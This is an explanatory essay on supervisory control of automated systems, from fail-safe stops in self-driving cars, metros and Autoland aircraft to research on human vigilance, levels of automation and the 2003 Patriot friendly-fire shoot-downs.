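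If a Level 3 driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimal risk maneuver. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, first gives the driver a series of warnings. A reporter for Good Morning America described flashing red lights, louder and louder beeping and a tug on the seat belt, with ten seconds to comply before the car would alert the authorities. Under the United Nations rules for such systems, the car then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than four meters per second squared. At that rate, stopping takes about four seconds and 35 meters from 60 kilometers per hour, or about nine seconds and 163 meters from 130.

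Early systems stopped in their own lane, which is tolerable in a traffic jam but dangerous on an open motorway. German rules accounted for this danger. According to SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today*, they limited Level 3 systems to 60 kilometers per hour unless the car could change lanes and pull over by itself.

A Level 4 car starts the maneuver to a safe stop without waiting for a driver, and ideally ends it at the roadside. It can do this only if its steering, brakes and electrical power still work after the original fault. Unlike a washing machine, which becomes safe when it loses power, a moving car needs these systems to stop safely, so it must carry backups for them. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes would mainly have to add fully redundant steering, braking and power to turn its newest Level 2 system into a Level 3 one.

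Driverless metros have an easier task because the track steers the trains. Lille, in northern France, opened one in 1983. In a typical modern system, the signaling gives each train permission to travel up to a certain point. An onboard computer keeps calculating whether the train could still stop before that point. Stopping from 80 kilometers per hour might take 190 meters. If the train is going too fast or loses contact with the signaling, the computer cuts the power that holds the emergency brakes off, so the brakes engage. The signaling keeps the trains behind from entering the occupied stretch. Staff in a control room then speak to the passengers and either restart the train remotely or send someone to drive it.

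When a train is on fire, stopping in a tunnel can be more dangerous than continuing. In 1995 a metro train with a driver caught fire in Baku, Azerbaijan, and stopped between stations in a tunnel. Nearly 300 people died. After a fire alarm, operators generally want a driverless train to continue to the next station if it can still move. Designers therefore have to give the train at least two safe states and a way to choose between them.

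An aircraft has the hardest route to a safe state. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, developed a system called Autoland for small aircraft, which the FAA first certified in 2020. It works in this order:

1. A passenger presses a guarded button, or the system activates itself after the pilot stops responding.
2. The autopilot steadies the aircraft, and screens in the cockpit tell the passengers what is happening.
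3. The computer picks an airport by comparing runway length, distance, fuel, weather and terrain.
4. The system transmits an emergency code and announces its plans by radio in a synthetic voice.
5. It flies to the runway, circling on the way if it needs to lose height.
6. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine.

A pilot who recovers can switch Autoland off at any point. The system was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland activated itself and landed the aircraft near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, so they could probably have landed by themselves, but they chose to leave Autoland on because they judged it safer.

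### Why carmakers gave up on the standby driver

Level 3 is a compromise between the first and second views. The car can stop by itself, but the driver is supposed to take over first. Some developers rejected this arrangement early. In 2013 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, let employees use a motorway system that needed a driver in reserve. Cameras in the cars recorded them putting on makeup, playing with their phones and, in one case, sleeping at about 55 miles per hour. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that these drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings. The company dropped the system and worked only on cars that needed no driver.

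Ford made a similar choice in 2016, when it promised Level 4 cars for taxi services by 2021. It missed that date, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, which was developing its driving software, and moved its effort to Level 2 and Level 3. Deciding against a standby driver is easier than building a car that can manage without one.

In November 2026 Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported that Mercedes and BMW, which had both sold Level 3 cars, were giving up Level 3 for the time being, while driver assistance took on more tasks and robotaxis spread. The companies give reasons other than Google's argument, so their withdrawal does not show that the industry has accepted it.

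BMW's reason is financial. Joachim Post, its head of development, said in March that demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable," BMWBLOG reported. He added that BMW would pursue higher levels of automation again once it had a workable business model. In late November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) also reported weak demand and continuing development.

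The lack of demand is easy to understand. BMW's system worked only on motorways at up to 60 kilometers per hour, and not in construction zones, in rain or below three degrees Celsius. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), it cost €6,000.

Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller also said in January that the company did not want to offer a system without much benefit to customers. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* lists the limits of the American version of Drive Pilot, including a top speed of 40 miles per hour and use only in daylight, in good weather and on certain highways in two states. Mercedes told WardsAuto that regulation was another reason, since approval in the United States goes state by state.

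At that time the company was still planning a faster Level 3 system. By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was talking about going straight to Level 4, with mass production after 2030, according to 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026). "For the time being" may therefore fit BMW better than Mercedes. A third group, Stellantis, shelved its own Level 3 program in 2025, which S&P Global (2026) attributes to high cost, complex validation and limited interest from buyers.

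Safety has played some part in these decisions. In 2021 BMW postponed Level 3 in its iX electric car, citing safety concerns (Fortune, 2021). TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), an analyst's note, argues that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it. This outsider's reading is plausible, but BMW has not said so itself.

The replacement systems also suggest that the retreat was not a victory for the second view. BMW's new motorway assistant works at up to 130 kilometers per hour, more than twice the old system's limit, and electrive expected it to cost about €1,450. As it is a Level 2 system, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road. The car does more of the driving, but safety depends more than before on a person reacting quickly. Buyers preferred this kind of system to one that could make itself safe but was slow, expensive and limited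 by the weather.

### When stopping is not safe, or nothing triggers it

The safe state for an aircraft is on the ground, which may be a long way off. An aircraft descending from 25,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute takes almost 17 minutes to get down, and everything it needs for the landing has to work throughout. Autoland spares the passengers from having to rescue themselves, but it relies on air traffic controllers and other pilots to act promptly to keep the way clear.

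A car can stop almost anywhere, but it may not be safe there. In December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked intersections. When a whole fleet responds to the same event in the same way, it can block traffic across a city, including fire engines. California now has rules for this. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, which in practice requires remote staff. Emergency officials can also tell a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes.

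A maneuver meant to make a machine safe can itself do harm if the machine has misjudged the situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and braked to a stop. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over, and the car dragged her 20 feet as it did so. The safest response would have been to stay put and wait for a person. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's license (Fortune, 2024).

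Cruise's car did detect that something had happened. A more basic problem is that a machine enters its safe state only if something triggers it, and an error that looks like normal operation won't. This problem led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways starting November 11, 2026.

In *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, Walford (2026) reports that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs six times in April. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 driving systems. According to its recall filing, the software sometimes did not recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides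 in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame.

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The order also bars testing without a driver on freeways, and it stands until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said it was working with the state to resume service and had restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance.

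Waymo's point about injuries is fair, and human drivers enter construction zones too. But the recall filing describes software that steered cars past the cones, though the cars were not broken in any ordinary sense. When the software failed to recognize the zone, nothing triggered a stop.

A washing machine's thermal fuse avoids this weakness because it is separate from the software and responds only to temperature. No sensor that simple can tell from a row of cones that a lane is closed. A second computer could check the first, but it would have to interpret the road about as well as the driving software does, and if its developers trained it on similar data, it might make the same mistakes. Information from outside the car, such as a live list of closures from road crews, would be more independent, but the crews would have to keep it up to date.

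Defenders of the second view can answer that Waymo's operating limits were too wide and that the DMV has now narrowed them. The company's service on ordinary streets continues, and its engineers can take as long as they need to fix the rest. The view allows for this kind of slow correction by people, but it does not help during an incident. On November 6, the day after the Burlingame incident, highway patrol cars were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo car tried to pass them. The Waymo changed lanes and slowed down only after one of the patrol cars moved across to block it.

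## The case for keeping the person at work

When an automatic system fails to detect its own error, a person has to step in. The third view of supervisory control is about whether that person will be ready. Someone who follows a navigation app across an unfamiliar city may not learn the route. If her phone dies halfway, she first has to work out where she is, which a driver who had found her own way would already know. An air traffic controller who has only watched a computer keep aircraft apart would have the same problem, and would have to solve it while the aircraft kept moving.

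People who hold this view think that understanding is largely a by-product of doing the work. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people remember words better if they produce them than if they only read them. Something similar may happen in air traffic control. A controller who decides to have one aircraft climb over another has to look at both and consider what else is nearby, so she knows why the first one is climbing and what to do if it levels off too early. If the computer makes the decision, the screen can show her the same climb, but she can watch it without thinking any of this through.

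A controller with full authority to overrule the machine may still be unprepared to do so after two hours with nothing to do. Under the third view, designers should therefore sometimes leave a person a task that the machine could do, perhaps better, so that she is prepared when it can't, even though this looks wasteful.

### The machine proposes and the person acts

The simplest design is a fixed intermediate level of automation, usually around level 4 on the ten-step scale, where the computer proposes a turn and the controller herself instructs the pilot. People who want a person in charge like this design because the controller may catch a bad proposal. On the third view, it has another benefit: by the afternoon, she will have thought about the traffic dozens of times, which should help her if the tool stops working.

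Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in 1995 using a car navigation task and an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. They compared five levels of automation: no help, recommendations, decisions that needed the person's consent, decisions the person could veto, and full automation. The program then failed, and people had to decide alone.

People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Under full automation, people still noticed the basic facts of the situation but understood less about what those facts meant for the task. Intermediate levels of automation preserved more awareness and led to better recovery than full automation did. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from actively working on information to passively receiving it.

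A later experiment showed that it also matters which parts of the task the person keeps. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people tried different ways of sharing these parts with a computer. Automating the carrying out of the chosen option helped most while everything worked, but it harmed recovery when the automation failed. When the person and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either did alone. People were more aware of the situation when the computer made the choice. A designer who picks an intermediate level of automation without considering which parts to automate could therefore end up with a poor arrangement.

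*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared a shared task with a fully automated one. Twelve pilots, averaging 1,183 flying hours, used a simulator in which they followed a flight path, responded to lights and gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. They always did the first two jobs by hand. In one six-minute trial, the computer found each target, identified it and fired the right weapon. In another, it left the firing to the pilot.

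Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average when they shared the targeting task with the computer, and in 3.81 seconds when the computer did all of it. However, they followed the flight path most accurately when the computer did all the targeting, and their workload ratings did not differ. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of the final release of a weapon. There may be strong moral reasons for that, but a gain of about half a second on one task, with a loss of accuracy on another, is weak support. The pilots also never had to take the targeting task back after a breakdown, so the experiment did not test whether sharing a task prepares people to recover.

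### The machine's share changes

A fixed level of automation may suit one part of a shift and not another. An air traffic controller may have too little to do with four aircraft at dawn and too much with twenty in the late afternoon. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected problems, including losses of efficiency and safety, to designers who set its type and level once and leave them fixed.

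Under adaptive automation, the level changes while the system is running. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, define it as a real-time change triggered by conditions such as poor performance or high workload. Suppose a computer can pass aircraft on to the next sector by itself. With invented numbers, a system that responds to workload might operate as follows:

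1. The computer counts the aircraft in the sector as a rough measure of the controller's workload.
2. When the count rises above 15, it takes over the job of passing aircraft on and displays a message to that effect.
3. The controller concentrates on keeping aircraft apart.
4. When the count falls below 10, the computer signals that the job is about to return to her.
5. She acknowledges the signal, and the computer stops doing the job.

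The gap between 10 and 15 aircraft prevents constant switching. If the computer used a single threshold of 12, the job would pass back and forth repeatedly while a sector hovered between 12 and 13 aircraft.

The other main version follows a schedule, so the controller might do the job by hand for ten minutes in every hour, whatever the traffic. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found some support for this in 1996. People who briefly took back an automated monitoring task became better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards.

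An automatic system can hand work back to the controller in response to her workload or on a schedule, and the two methods have opposite weaknesses. A system that responds to workload gives her more to do when she might be bored, but takes work away when traffic is heaviest. If it fails then, she has to resume a job she hasn't been doing. A schedule keeps her in practice but may return the job just as a storm arrives. A designer could schedule periods of manual work and postpone any that fall in heavy traffic, but the controller would then get no practice in heavy traffic.

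O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. It also helped them recognize failures and recover. That benefit matters most to the third view, but it has the least evidence, and O'Hara and Higgins described the research on it as limited.

Hancock warns that switching has its own drawbacks, which people face whenever they take up manual control, give it up or resume it. They may also lose track of whose job it is. With a fixed division of work, a controller knows that passing aircraft on is her job, but with an adaptive one she has to remember whether it is currently hers or the computer's. If she gets this wrong, either nobody does the job or both try to. The pilots who confused two modes of the A320's autopilot made a similar mistake, and adaptive automation adds more modes to confuse.

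An adaptive system also needs to predict what the person will do. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) proposes a way to check this before anyone builds the system. The method starts with a detailed computer simulation of a driver's thinking that runs in 50-millisecond steps. A learning program repeatedly queries the simulation and reduces it to a much simpler model with a limited number of states.

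The method then treats driving as a game between the automation and a simplified model of the driver. The automation wins if it can keep the car safe whatever the modeled driver does. For example, it might give an inattentive driver a slight alert, then brake hard if she doesn't react. If no winning strategy exists, the designer either refines the model of the driver or gives the automation more control over the car. The designer then tests any winning strategy against the original, more detailed simulation.

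This method can reveal, before anybody is at risk, that a car needs to detect inattention earlier or brake harder. But the proof of safety covers only behavior that the simplified driver can produce. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried the method on a simplified driving scenario with a simulated driver, and real drivers will do things that neither model includes.

### The machine consults the person before its limit

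An automatic system can also reduce its autonomy gradually, by bringing a person into a decision before it runs out of acceptable options. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, describes such a design for a future air traffic system. The automation keeps the aircraft apart while the controller works on longer-term plans. When the automation reaches the limit of what it may decide alone, it brings the controller into the decision.

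In one worked example, flights SAS123 and KLM456 are on course to pass less than five nautical miles apart. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 slightly to the right. But aircraft must normally stay 2.5 miles from the border with the neighboring sector, and this turn would take the flight 1.7 miles closer than that. A left turn breaks no rule but makes the flight longer. The controller could call her colleague in the neighboring sector and ask for an exception, which the automation has no authority or means to do.

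The process has four steps:

1. The automation identifies a decision that it should not make alone.
2. It works out whether to consult the controller, when to do so and how to put the question.
3. The controller reads the question, makes any call she needs to make, and answers.
4. The automation turns SAS123 right if she has obtained permission, and left if she hasn't.

The second step takes the most care. Suppose the automation needs an answer by 10:11 to turn the aircraft in time. If the designers have decided that a controller should always have at least two minutes to answer, the question must appear by 10:09. It also shouldn't appear too early, because forecasts far ahead are unreliable and too many early questions would swamp the controller. She can adjust the earliest time, and if she has set it at eight minutes before the deadline, the question can appear from 10:03. Between 10:03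 and 10:09, the system looks for a good moment using signs of her workload, such as her eye movements and computer use. If she is busy throughout, it turns the aircraft left without asking.

The wording of the message matters too. A controller who is asked whether SAS123 should turn left or right has to study the positions of the aircraft before she can answer. Nylin and colleagues prefer a message with the rule, the size of the exception, a report of no conflicting traffic in the next sector, and the question of whether the exception is acceptable. She can answer that question without switching to a different kind of work.

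If she never replies, SAS123 flies a few extra miles and nobody is in danger. This feature comes from the second view, and it makes the consultation much less stressful than an urgent takeover request. It also limits the design to decisions that can wait, and Nylin and colleagues leave critical situations to alarms and backup systems.

They worked out the design with a scripted traffic simulation and no human participants, so it is still a proposal, though a promising one. It also has a weakness from the third camp's point of view. Because of the question, the controller doesn't have to think about individual aircraft, so she gets practice in granting exceptions but very little in keeping aircraft apart, which she would have to do if the automation failed completely.

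### Giving the watcher something to do

If the machine rarely needs help, designers can invent work for the supervisor. Kim tested this in a 2019 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, with eight students who were not professional controllers. The students supervised a simulated sector of about 12 aircraft, running at twice normal speed. The automation resolved every conflict until it failed, either after 7 minutes or after 29 minutes of supervision spread over three runs.

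While the automation worked, the student got a yes-or-no question about the traffic roughly every 100 seconds and had 30 seconds to answer. Some runs used easier questions, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. Others included harder questions that required looking ahead, such as whether one aircraft had to overtake another to avoid a later conflict with a third.

A minute after the automation failed, students rated their workload lower in the runs with harder questions. That is encouraging, because a sudden peak in workload is one of the dangers of taking over. But the harder questions did not reliably keep aircraft farther apart, shorten their detours or reduce the number of instructions students gave. Every run included questions, so the experiment could not show whether questions are better than none. With only eight students, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

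The students' comments may be more useful to designers than the measurements. They found some easy questions trivial, and half of them found some of the hard ones ambiguous and guessed. The tool annoyed students more if they had already experienced an early failure, perhaps because they were watching closely and the questions interrupted them. But they valued questions that pointed them to a pair of aircraft that would later come into conflict.

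Professional controllers might have even less patience with a quiz. The most welcome questions were those a good controller would already be asking herself, and Kim recommends tying future questions more closely to the main task. A supervisor who finds the work pointless may learn to do it with as little thought as possible, which would defeat its purpose.

### Do people recover worse when machines do more?

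All of these designs are based on the assumption that people handle failures worse when the machine has been doing more of the work. The main evidence is Onnasch and colleagues' analysis of 18 experiments. They call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and ranked how well people did with each. They compared the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau, which runs from 1, when the rankings agree on every pair, to −1, when they disagree on every pair. Suppose people recover best with the least automated of three versions, worst with the middle one and second best with the most automated. The rankings then agree on one pair and disagree on two, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Across the experiments, the averages were:

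| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the pattern, but the experiments varied a lot. Endsley and Kiris's experiment gave −0.84 for both recovery and awareness. Endsley and Kaber's gave almost zero for recovery and 0.60 for awareness, the opposite of the predicted direction. Onnasch and colleagues also found no middle level of automation that gives people the benefits without the drawbacks. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern.

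That recommendation depends on six experiments in which the automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions. Only two of the six measured recovery, so the average tau of −0.90 for recovery is much weaker evidence than it appears. It is still sensible for designers to be careful at the line between information and action.

Another weakness was that students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments and experts in only three. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that the results would apply to professionals. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so an experiment on a simple task may be a poor guide to work in a power station.

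In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reexamined four simulator studies of nuclear plants. In one, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with faults. The researchers identified 17 occasions on which operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but closer analysis did not show the expected harm to their performance. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on operators' awareness, workload or handling of failures. For a third, the researchers tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios but could justify almost any answer, depending on how they counted.

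*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports the fourth study in full. Licensed crews in a full-scale simulator followed procedures with different amounts of computer help. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures about equally well at every level. However, the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop and cooperating with the system when it was more automated.

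Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when a computer's help disappears or is wrong. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed, but the computer that guided the crews through the procedure kept working. More help from a working computer could well make it easier to deal with a broken valve.

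Wickens and colleagues also criticized the measure of awareness. Operators had to say which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference after failures. Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own reports deserved more weight because these did fit the predicted pattern.

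Jamieson and Skraaning answered that null results are still informative and that the effect may be trivially small outside the laboratory. In 2024 they proposed a wider definition of automation failure, which includes faults in the sensors and equipment that an automatic system depends on. This is fair, because such faults contribute to real accidents. In 2009 a faulty altimeter caused the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines jet to cut power too early near Amsterdam, although the throttle was working as designed. But even under the wider definition, the valve experiment didn't test losing the computer's help.

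Researchers still disagreed about the trade-off in 2025. Johnson (2025) treats it as clear and turns to intermediate or adaptive levels of automation as a remedy. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), who study computer-based procedures in nuclear plants, say only that automation may reduce awareness.

The laboratory evidence gives designers good reason to worry about a tool that chooses actions and then fails. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for a controller with years of experience, and the nuclear studies suggest that it could be small in some settings. An experiment to settle the question for air traffic would use working controllers, measure both routine work and recovery, and make the tool itself fail without warning. Until someone runs that experiment, a company that predicts an intermediate level of automation will keep its operators ready to take over should test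 that prediction on them.

### The price of staying ready

Even if sharing the work is effective, it makes flights less efficient every day and helps only when something fails. Suppose a controller who chooses the turns herself adds ten seconds of flying to each conflict, compared with a fully automatic system, and she handles 20 conflicts an hour. Sharing then adds 200 seconds of flying an hour. If the automation fails once every ten hours, that is about 33 minutes of extra flying per failure, which is small compared with the benefit of having a controller who is ready. If it fails once every thousand hours, the extra flying rises to almost 56 hours per failure.

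The invented figures illustrate a real difficulty. As machines become more reliable, keeping a person ready to take over requires more effort for each failure that occurs. That effort may still be justified if a failure could cause a collision. It is harder to justify when the machine has a safe state, which is why owners of washing machines are not expected to practise running them by hand.

Sharing may also make normal operation less safe. If the machine avoids conflicts better than the controller does, leaving the decisions to her will lead to some errors that full automation would have prevented. Those errors happen in routine work, where the evidence for the benefit of more automation is strongest, while the benefit of keeping her ready to take over is less certain. A regulator who requires sharing has to be willing to accept some accidents in routine work to prevent accidents when the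 controller must take over.

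## Can people notice failures and keep their skills?

Anyone expected to take over when an automatic system fails has to notice the failure and still know how to do the system's job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons for doubting that people can do either. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from cockpits.

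### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued that designers see the operator as unreliable and therefore automate as much as they can. But designers make mistakes too, and the operator has to cope with the results. The operator is also left with every task that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and said that designers might give little thought to helping the operator do them.

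One of the tasks left to operators is monitoring. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also have no good way to check the computer's decisions. The computer is there because it can process more factors than a person can, and faster, so operators can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

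The operator's other remaining task is taking over, which requires skills that monitoring doesn't exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but one who is out of practice may overshoot, correct and overshoot again. She then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections. She also needs to know how the plant behaves, and people forget knowledge they don't use. She needs a picture of what the plant has been doing lately, too. In manually controlled plants, operators would build up this picture by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, but an operator who has to respond immediately to an alarm doesn't have that time.

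The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, but later supervisors would not have that experience. A reliable plant also gives them few chances to learn on the job, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper reviewed other people's research and reported no new experiments. Its claims about noticing failures and keeping skills need separate evidence, because a supervisor may notice a failure but be too out of practice to handle it, or the reverse.

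### Watching for rare events

Research on noticing began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar observers missed more and more of the signals on their screens as a flight went on. The observers, who were searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, were thoroughly trained and had strong reasons to do well.

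In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments with other tasks found that most of the decline happens within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it within the first 15.

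A decline of this size falls far short of the impossibility that Bainbridge described. In many experiments, people remained just as able to tell signals from non-signals but became less willing to report them, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. Their ability to tell the two apart fell mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those where signals were faint or events came quickly. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, performance barely declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

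Most supervisors have other work to do, unlike Mackworth's volunteers. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple computer flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout. For others, it alternated every ten minutes between catching 9 out of 16 and catching 14 out of 16.

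People with the changeable routine caught 82 percent of the malfunctions the routine missed, while those with the steady routine caught only 33 percent. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had no steering or fuel to manage, they caught failures very efficiently with either routine. So they could see the failures, but missed them because they were attending to the other tasks.

This experiment compared steady with changing reliability, and people missed one malfunction in eight even under the better of the two. Later researchers made failures much rarer. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman included just one failure in a 30-minute session. In the more complex tasks, fewer people caught it when it occurred in the last ten minutes than when it occurred in the first ten. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, found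 that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. People also got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience with them, and those who trusted the system more monitored it less well.

Professional air traffic controllers show some of the same weaknesses. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman reported in 2001 that controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored traffic than when they actively controlled it. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), they gave experienced controllers a tool that predicted conflicts. The tool improved performance and reduced workload when it worked, but when it was inaccurate, controllers using it were worse at detecting a particular conflict than those who had no tool.

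But in 1989, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone of the FAA had people monitor simulated air traffic with a computer aid that occasionally failed to detect a problem. People detected the problems it missed about as efficiently as they did without any aid, so complacency is not inevitable. One explanation, suggested by the 1993 experiment, is that a supervisor with little other work has less reason to look away.

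### Why a better machine can get worse supervision

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they aren't relying on a machine. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Signal detection theory, which separates how well people see from how willing they are to report, shows why this can be sensible. Let *p* be the probability that the machine has failed at any given check, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the supervisor should report a failure only if what she sees is at least *β* times as likely after a failure as in normal running, where

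*β* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a missed failure)

Suppose missing a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the machine has failed at one check in a hundred, *β* is about 0.1 and even a weak sign is worth reporting. If it has failed at one check in 100,000, *β* is about 100. A sign that is 50 times as likely after a failure as in normal running then probably means nothing, and she should ignore it even allowing for the harm of a miss. She will therefore miss more of the failures that occur, although her eyesight and motivation haven't changed.

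Improving the machine may still be worthwhile. Say it fails 100 times a year and the supervisor catches 80 of the failures, leaving 20. An improved version fails 10 times a year and she catches only 3, leaving 7. That is much safer than before, but a designer who assumed she would keep catching 80 percent would have expected only 2 missed failures.

People often call three different things "complacency". A bored supervisor tries to watch, but her mind wanders, as may have happened to some of Mackworth's volunteers. A complacent supervisor trusts the machine too much, so she checks it less often than its record and the stakes justify. A third supervisor checks rarely because she thinks her attention is more useful elsewhere, and she may be right. If she looks at a gauge every ten minutes and a fault shows for only two, she will miss the fault four times out of five, even if ten minutes is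 the best interval she could have chosen.

For this reason Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Researchers also need a standard for how often the person should have looked. The 1993 experiment had no such standard, so some of its participants may have decided that steering mattered more. The right remedy depends on why the person missed the failure. Breaks may help a bored supervisor, and experience of failures may correct a complacent one, but a supervisor who is sensibly busy with other tasks needs an alarm or fewer tasks.

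### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews supervising the Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can either recommend firing or fire automatically while the crew watches. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that on March 22, a battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Believing they were defending themselves, the crew accepted the recommendation to fire and killed both men on board.

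On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the battery had received an order to ready its launchers, not to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and these two aircraft in that phase of the war. That is two errors in 11 engagements, but the error rate is much lower if one also counts all the aircraft that the system left alone. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. The batteries had perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile,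 so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews' part in this. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) described how the job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, and named loss of situation awareness and decay of skill as the main dangers. They complained that the Army did not understand the new job well enough to design for it or train people to do it. They did not want to go back to manual control, because ballistic missiles approach too fast for it.

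According to an Army briefing from July 2003, the Army had trained the officers in charge of firing to concentrate on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), as quoted by Breaking Defense, calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system." Such a crew has the authority to refuse but doesn't know enough to see when it should.

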